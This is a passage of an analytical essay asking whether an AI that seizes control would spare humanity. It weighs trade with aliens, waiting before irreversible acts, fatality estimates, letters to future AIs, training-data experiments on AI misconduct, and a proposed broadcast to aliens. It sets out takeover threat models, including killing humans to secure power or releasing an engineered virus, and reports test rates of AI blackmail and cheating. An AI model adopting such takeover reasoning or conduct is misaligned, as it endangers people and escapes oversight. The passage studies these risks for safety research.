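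Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that turns out to provide, rather than a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share as the owner gets richer. A month's delay loses the AI about 25 billion stars, so an AI willing to give up a million stars for humanity would not accept even that, while one willing to give up a billionth of whatever it had would accept years of delay.

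He thinks the first kind of caring is fairly natural, since even quite utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that societies spend more than that on many things they hardly care about, including respect for gods they doubt exist. Greenblatt's critics expect this habit to be unique to humans. One argued that a superintelligence that ignored absolute quantities like this would be much worse at many other things.

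The disagreement matters less for an indifferent AI, which would keep humans only for what it might gain from them. In the border example, the AI gives up 20 galaxies for an expected gain worth 2,000. If the universe were half as large, both amounts would halve and the AI would make the same choice.

Keeping humans alive is worthwhile for the AI only if the benefit grows with its territory. The benefit of peace with alien neighbors probably does, because a larger civilization has more to protect. The amount aliens would offer for living humans may not. Suppose there were a one in ten chance that compassionate aliens would offer a galaxy, which is an enormous amount for eight billion people. The offer would be worth a tenth of a galaxy on average, but even a month's delay would lose the AI a quarter of a galaxy, so it would turn the deal down.

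An AI might also have many other small claims on its resources. Yudkowsky observes that if Arnault spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money before he had done three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. A commenter on Greenblatt's post made the same point about an AI with a vast number of weak preferences. This limit doesn't apply to projects that bring in more resources than they use, because the AI can do all of them. But it would still have to notice the option of keeping humans alive and carry it out. Greenblatt thinks it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI would have a slight motive to keep people alive and never act on it. Human organizations rarely do well at tiny aims unrelated to their main work.

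### Waiting before doing something irreversible

Turchin answers much of this uncertainty by arguing that the AI can always kill people later. In *Message to Any Future AI*, he advises it to put off every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself and explored the universe. He adds that working out whether humans are useful might require simulating other AIs and modeling much of the cosmos. A young AI could spare people and leave that work until it had the computing power of a galaxy.

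Keeping humans alive also has value because it lets the AI decide later whether to kill them. Suppose the AI thinks humans are equally likely to gain it 10⁻⁸ of its resources or to lose it the same amount. Their expected value is zero, so if the AI had to make a permanent decision now, keeping them would not be worth the resources. But if it will learn which is true before any harm happens, it can keep them if they are beneficial and kill them otherwise. That option is worth 5 × 10⁻⁹ of its resources on average, five times the resources needed to keep humans alive.

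Waiting sets the AI back, which weakens this argument. If Greenblatt is right that the AI mainly loses time at the start, nearly all of the loss comes before it has learned anything. But once people were in their shelters, the AI would gain almost nothing by killing them, so it might keep them alive for even a small remaining chance that they would be useful.

The AI might also learn quickly whether any aliens would care about humans. If it concluded within a few years that none would, its uncertainty would have protected people only for those years, and they would then survive only until somebody needed the space they occupied.

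Storing copies of people would also preserve most of the AI's options, and Turchin asks that if the AI must kill humanity, it do so reversibly, by freezing or scanning brains. The case for waiting therefore gives the AI a reason to keep people alive mainly insofar as it might need witnesses who had lived under its rule the whole time.

### How humans could make things worse

Humans left alive might build a rival superintelligence if the AI didn't watch them closely enough. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion. Another commenter points out that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep that person alive.

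If Christiano is right, the risk makes little difference to an established AI. Even a one in a billion chance of losing everything would only double the cost in the example, and the benefit would still be 50 times as large. But a new AI would be very unlikely to spare people for the sake of an encounter with aliens if killing them would raise its chance of keeping power by a tenth of a percentage point. That gain would be 10,000 times the benefit of 10⁻⁷.

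Turchin replies that killing people is a poor way for a new AI to protect itself. It needs them to run power stations and make parts, and an attack would unite them against it. Once it has its own machines and no human weapon can hurt it, it no longer needs to attack. He thinks there would probably be no period in which an AI could survive without people but still had to fear them, and that any such period would be very short.

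That seems too hopeful. An AI could have enough robots to repair its computers and still be vulnerable to a nuclear strike. One commenter on Greenblatt's post expects a rogue AI to release an engineered virus as soon as it has enough robots, because its plans become much simpler with nobody left to interfere. Greenblatt is less sure, because he thinks an attack might provoke a stronger response and an AI might do better by building up control gradually.

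Free human ambassadors could also turn the aliens against the AI. If they were as likely to ruin an agreement as to secure one, m would be zero even if they had a lot of influence on the outcome.

Some aliens may want humans dead, or may object to how the AI keeps them. Others may be kind without caring whether humans in particular survive. A commenter on another copy of Greenblatt's post argued that aliens would protect people only if they would regret the loss of humanity in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for.

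### Whether tiny probabilities cancel

A common objection compares the argument to Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. But one can also imagine a god who punishes believers. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* made a similar point about aliens, who might want many different things done with humans. If the AI doesn't know which wishes are more common, it might treat them as canceling out.

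If the good possibilities are worth 10⁻⁷ and keeping humans alive has a cost of 10⁻⁹, then keeping them alive is worthwhile unless the bad possibilities cancel at least 99% of the good ones' value. It would be a strange coincidence for two unrelated sets of possibilities to match so closely.

But the bad possibilities could also outweigh the good ones. An AI's best estimate might be that humans are a net danger, and then even a tiny difference would count against keeping them alive. Christiano makes this point about an AI's own preferences, arguing that when so little else is at stake, a very weak preference for or against keeping humans alive decides the outcome.

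Turchin gives two reasons to expect that an AI would gain more than it loses by keeping humans alive. First, it can reduce the risks of keeping them as far as it likes, but it cannot undo their extinction. Second, he offers around 40 separate arguments for sparing people, and thinks their combined probability is substantial even if each is weak.

The first reason is a good one for an AI that is already secure. The second depends on how independent the arguments are. If each of 40 independent arguments had a one in a thousand chance of being right, there would be a 3.9% chance that at least one was. But many of Turchin's arguments assume that somebody powerful cares how the AI treated its creators. If all 40 depended on that one assumption, and it had a one in a thousand chance of being true, the chance that at least one argument was right would be at most one in a thousand.

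An AI might also ignore very small probabilities as a rule, because otherwise anybody could control it with wild promises. Turchin replies that some of the relevant probabilities are not small. That is fair for the chance of meeting aliens, which is well above one in ten in many models. His reply is less clearly right about the chance that living humans would change the result, which is one in ten thousand in the border example.

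### How many people would die

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would carry a 25% chance of human extinction and kill 50% of people in expectation. These estimates reflect many considerations besides aliens. He attributes about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, about 5 to the takeover itself, and about 4 to AIs that actively want people dead. If humanity survives, he still expects about 35% of people to die, which brings total expected deaths to roughly half.

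Aliens mainly affect the industrial part. Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and 20% likely that such a motive wouldn't be enough. He later estimated the possible sources of this motive separately, giving a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to give up more than a ten-billionth of their resources. He put the chance that trade would give them an equally strong incentive at 75%, provided that they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered them more for something else.

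If those two sources were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%. Greenblatt says they are related, so the figure should be lower. His 75% also includes bargains with civilizations that the AI never meets, and he does not say how much of it comes from physical encounters.

The reader who doubted that aliens would miss humanity estimated a 5–10% chance that aliens would motivate the AI, counting acausal trade and physical encounters together. Replacing Greenblatt's 75% with this estimate reduces the chance of at least one motive from 84% to about 40%. The reader also put the chance of AIs caring for their own reasons at about 1%, much lower than Greenblatt did.

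Greenblatt also became somewhat more pessimistic. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something as bad to them, to about 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%, and said that much of the change in his views came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects about 89% of people to die if an AI takes over. He thinks a takeover that kills around half of humanity is unlikely, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and they would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few kill an intermediate share.

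Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate how many future galaxies it would lose by sparing people. When current systems defy their users, he argues, they are usually hallucinating or acting out a malicious character. An AI in that state might kill everyone even at great risk to itself, and concern about what aliens might think a billion years later would be unlikely to stop it.

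## Attempts to strengthen the incentive with messages

An AI could overlook the reasons for keeping people alive, so several writers have addressed letters to future AIs. Two of them have also proposed a radio broadcast to aliens, who might otherwise never ask how the AI had treated its creators.

### Letters to a future AI

Turchin expects a self-improving AI to read what people have written about AI before it reads about anything else. In *Message to Any Future AI* he warns that much of this literature describes how an AI might deceive its owners, escape and take over the world, and that a new AI could mistake the description for advice. He intends his message to counter that influence. He addresses it mainly to a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, and hopes it will read the text before it does anything irreversible. He also mentions that people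 could change an AI's behavior by adding suitable texts to its training data.

Miller and his co-authors use both routes in their 2023 letter. They assume that the AI will read the letter before it can destroy humanity, and they encouraged readers to share copies so that the letter would reach future models' training data. Chakrabarti (2025), whose *Epistle to the Successor* revises that letter, also wants the revised text in training data and hopes that people, and perhaps AIs, will keep improving it.

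Turchin estimates that publishing his message raises humanity's chance of survival by about 1%. He puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1% too. Both figures can be right only if an unsafe AI is nearly certain to arise. If the chance of an unsafe AI is 50%, the message raises the chance of survival by about half a percentage point.

He accepts that it would fail with many kinds of AI. Some would be too simple to follow an argument, some would be fighting a rival AI, and some would be built to ignore unlikely possibilities. An AI that wrongly believed it was already benevolent would also see no reason to change.

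### Whether the AI would need to be told

One commenter on the 2023 letter put its chance of making a difference at 0%, to the nearest percent. An AI able to wipe out humanity would find any sound argument about trade with aliens on its own, and a letter should not make it accept an unsound one. Chakrabarti concedes that the AI probably already knows the arguments and can refute them, and says the effort is probably "quixotic".

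Turchin's best reply is that thinking takes time. He needed about a year to reach most of his conclusions, so an AI that thought 100 times faster would need three or four days. But an AI about to take over the world has good reason to spend a few days considering the consequences. If the argument has a one in ten chance of being sound, the letter would work 1% of the time only if one in ten AIs capable of a takeover missed the argument on their own and then accepted it when they read it, which seems like a high proportion.

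Turchin also includes weak arguments on purpose, hoping that at least one will work. But an AI that weak arguments could sway might be swayed just as easily by someone else's. The hostile reply to the 2023 letter, also addressed to the AI, suggests that it deliberately ruin the Earth's biosphere so that people could not multiply there and build rival AIs. Turchin foresaw competing messages and wrote in his own that all later "simulation prophets" are phony, but anyone else can make the same claim.

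Letters about aliens might do harm. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* argues that developers should try to design the first advanced AI not to think about aliens at all. Simulating an alien civilization in enough detail could create conscious beings and mistreat them, and an AI that modeled a dangerous alien mind might come under its influence.

### Experiments with training data

A text could also affect an AI without persuading it, by shaping what it learns about how AIs behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some models, about 1% of the training data consisted of invented articles, papers and stories in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice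 and acted either well or badly.

The models then had to choose between two actions, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or one loyal to the AI itself. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. The rate fell to 9% with the good examples and rose to 51% with the bad ones. On questions that matched none of the invented texts, good examples cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while bad ones made no difference. The benefit persisted after further training as a chat assistant. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

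A 4,000-token letter would be less than a hundred-millionth of that training data. The invented texts were more than a million times as long as the letter.

The effect was weaker in a larger model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same documents on a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The documents about well-behaved AIs still helped on questions like those of Tice and colleagues. In more realistic chats, however, the first two versions usually behaved similarly, and at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, for instance on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating,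 their average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by drawing the model's attention to misconduct, regardless of how the AI in the story behaved. If so, a letter asking an AI to spare humanity could have much the same effect as a reply urging it not to.

Anthropic had more success with texts about its own model's character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic had written for it, together with stories about admirable AIs. This cut its blackmail rate in a test from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, training on examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced misconduct to about 3%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two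 models given identical later training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different accounts of their intended behavior.

Reasons work better than bare examples, which is encouraging for people who write letters full of reasons. But Anthropic used its texts to teach the model to value good conduct, whereas the letter writers mostly try to persuade an indifferent AI that sparing people would serve its other goals.

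Later training can also undo such lessons. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters. In their main test, a model had to choose a crew for a trading voyage, either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. They first trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favor profit reduced this to 13%.

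The model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. An AI could similarly recite the case for sparing humans but still act on whatever its later training had rewarded.

None of these experiments tested arguments about aliens. They make it plausible that developers could influence an AI with a large body of carefully chosen text, but give little reason to expect a few letters on the internet to have much effect.

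### A broadcast to the aliens

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, which James Miller and Alexey Turchin posted on LessWrong on 12 November 2025, proposes a message to aliens. It would warn them not to run code or build anything from instructions sent from Earth until they had verified that no hostile AI controlled the planet. It would also ask them to treat an AI according to how it had treated its creators.

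The warning matters because the quickest way for an AI to spread might be to transmit a program that takes over any civilization that runs it. If aliens refuse to run the program, the AI has to send ships, which are slower. Miller and Turchin argue that this would make a takeover of Earth slightly less attractive.

They would aim at distant aliens first, on the grounds that nearby ones are probably watching Earth already. Their example is a civilization in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. If the AI's ships travel at 90% of the speed of light and leave soon after the broadcast, the message arrives ahead of them by

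2,500,000 / 0.9 − 2,500,000 ≈ 280,000 years

The civilization could use that time to build defenses and might later punish the AI if it had exterminated humanity. Ships traveling at 99% of the speed of light would cut the lead to about 25,000 years. The length of the lead hardly matters for the rule about creators, because aliens only need to hear of the rule before they meet the AI.

One reader pointed out that light takes about 280,000 years to cross Andromeda and return, so a civilization spread across that galaxy would struggle to coordinate. Another replied that the message would reach many places at nearly the same time, and each could prepare locally. But a radio beam like the one from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico would be only about 1,200 light years wide when it reached Andromeda, so covering the galaxy would take thousands of transmissions.

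### Could anyone receive and understand it?

Readers asked how much power the broadcast would need and how large the receiver would have to be, but nobody gave figures. Before the Arecibo radio telescope collapsed in 2020, it could send a beam as strong, in the direction it pointed, as the signal from a 20-trillion-watt transmitter broadcasting equally in all directions. Broadcasting that strongly in every direction would take about as much power as all of humanity uses, so the sender would have to choose a target.

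Based on the sensitivity figures of Sheikh and colleagues, aliens in Andromeda would need a dish about 42 kilometers wide to detect such a beam within an hour. Reading a message would take longer, because a receiver needs at least kT ln 2 of energy for each bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature that corresponds to its background noise. At 20 kelvin, this dish would collect enough energy for one bit about every 48 seconds. A four-kilobyte message would take about 18 days, even with perfect coding.

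An advanced civilization could build that dish, so power does not rule the idea out. The dish would still have to be pointing at the Sun when the message arrived, so the sender would need to repeat the message for a long time. A typical neighbor in the grabby aliens model is much harder to reach. At 790 million light years, the signal would be 100,000 times fainter, and the dish would have to be slightly wider than the Earth.

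Decoding the message may be harder than receiving it. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* mentions CosmicOS, an artificial language meant to be intelligible to anyone who understands physics and computing. A commenter asked whether physicists who had never seen it could work it out. Turchin knew of no such test, but noted that people have broken much more complex codes. The commenter replied that codebreakers know the hidden text is meaningful and in a language somebody speaks, while aliens would know neither of these things.

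Turchin suggests starting with simple pictures. A picture can show where the Earth is, but it can hardly explain what an AI is, who its creators are, or what counts as treating them well. Aliens might learn such ideas from a large library, but 20 gigabytes of text would take more than 200,000 years to send to that dish.

### Who would benefit, and who might attack

Another critic argued that the warning could help aliens only during the couple of centuries between discovering radio and either destroying themselves or becoming wiser. An Arecibo-like beam might cover five million stars in Andromeda. If every one of those stars had a civilization that went through one such 200-year period in five billion years, the message would reach an average of 0.2 civilizations at the right time. Few people think civilizations are nearly that common.

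Miller and Turchin answer that sending the message takes few resources and could bring an enormous benefit. The objection also does not apply to the creators rule, because an old civilization could adopt that rule as easily as a young one.

The broadcast might lead aliens to attack. In a "dark forest" universe, civilizations hide because any stranger could be dangerous. Miller and Turchin think the broadcast adds little risk, because the Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. They also expect that humans will probably have a superintelligence to defend them by the time anyone responds. A radio reply from Andromeda would arrive five million years after the broadcast.

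This is less reassuring for nearby stars, which the proposal would also target. The broadcast would reveal that a species is about to build something that could threaten the whole galaxy, whereas oxygen in the air reveals only that there is life. Aliens 50 light years away could learn of the danger in 50 years and decide to attack before it grew. A commenter also worried that the message would give aliens the idea of building an artificial mind if they had never thought of it.

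If the AI seized control a year after the broadcast, it could send a far stronger signal to the same places, saying that the first message was a hoax. Aliens who had understood the warning would have reason to distrust the second signal, but most aliens would receive only the stronger one.

### What the messages could change

Keeping humans alive is worthwhile for the AI when p × m × v × d > C. A letter can change the AI's estimates of these terms, or make it consider the question before it acts, but it does not change their true values. The inequality assumes that the AI is indifferent to people, so it would no longer apply if a text changed the AI's values and made it care about them.

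A broadcast could raise p, the chance of meeting aliens who care in some way about humans. With the numbers from the earlier border example and no discounting, p must be above one in a thousand to give the AI enough incentive to keep humans alive. If no aliens would care without being asked, the broadcast alone would have to raise p from zero to above that level.

The broadcast could also raise m, the difference that living humans make compared with a substitute. If aliens who followed the rule refused every agreement with an AI that had kept only scans, m would be 1, and on the same numbers a one in ten million chance of meeting them would be enough to justify keeping humans alive. The proposed rule requires only that the AI treated its creators well. It would protect people better if it specified that stored copies don't count, although aliens would still have to detect fakes. The broadcast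 would not make the encounter happen sooner, so it would not help people under an AI that heavily discounts the distant future.

If no alien is within range, p is zero and no broadcast can raise it, but both kinds of message could still influence an AI that did not know this. Miller and Turchin expect the broadcast to enter training data too, so it would also act as a letter. An AI would have to wait five million years before it could rule out a reply from Andromeda, and even then silence might mean only that the aliens were hiding. Neither kind of message would protect people once the AI was confident that it was alone. Training that made the AI care about people would still protect them, and developers can attempt that without mentioning aliens.
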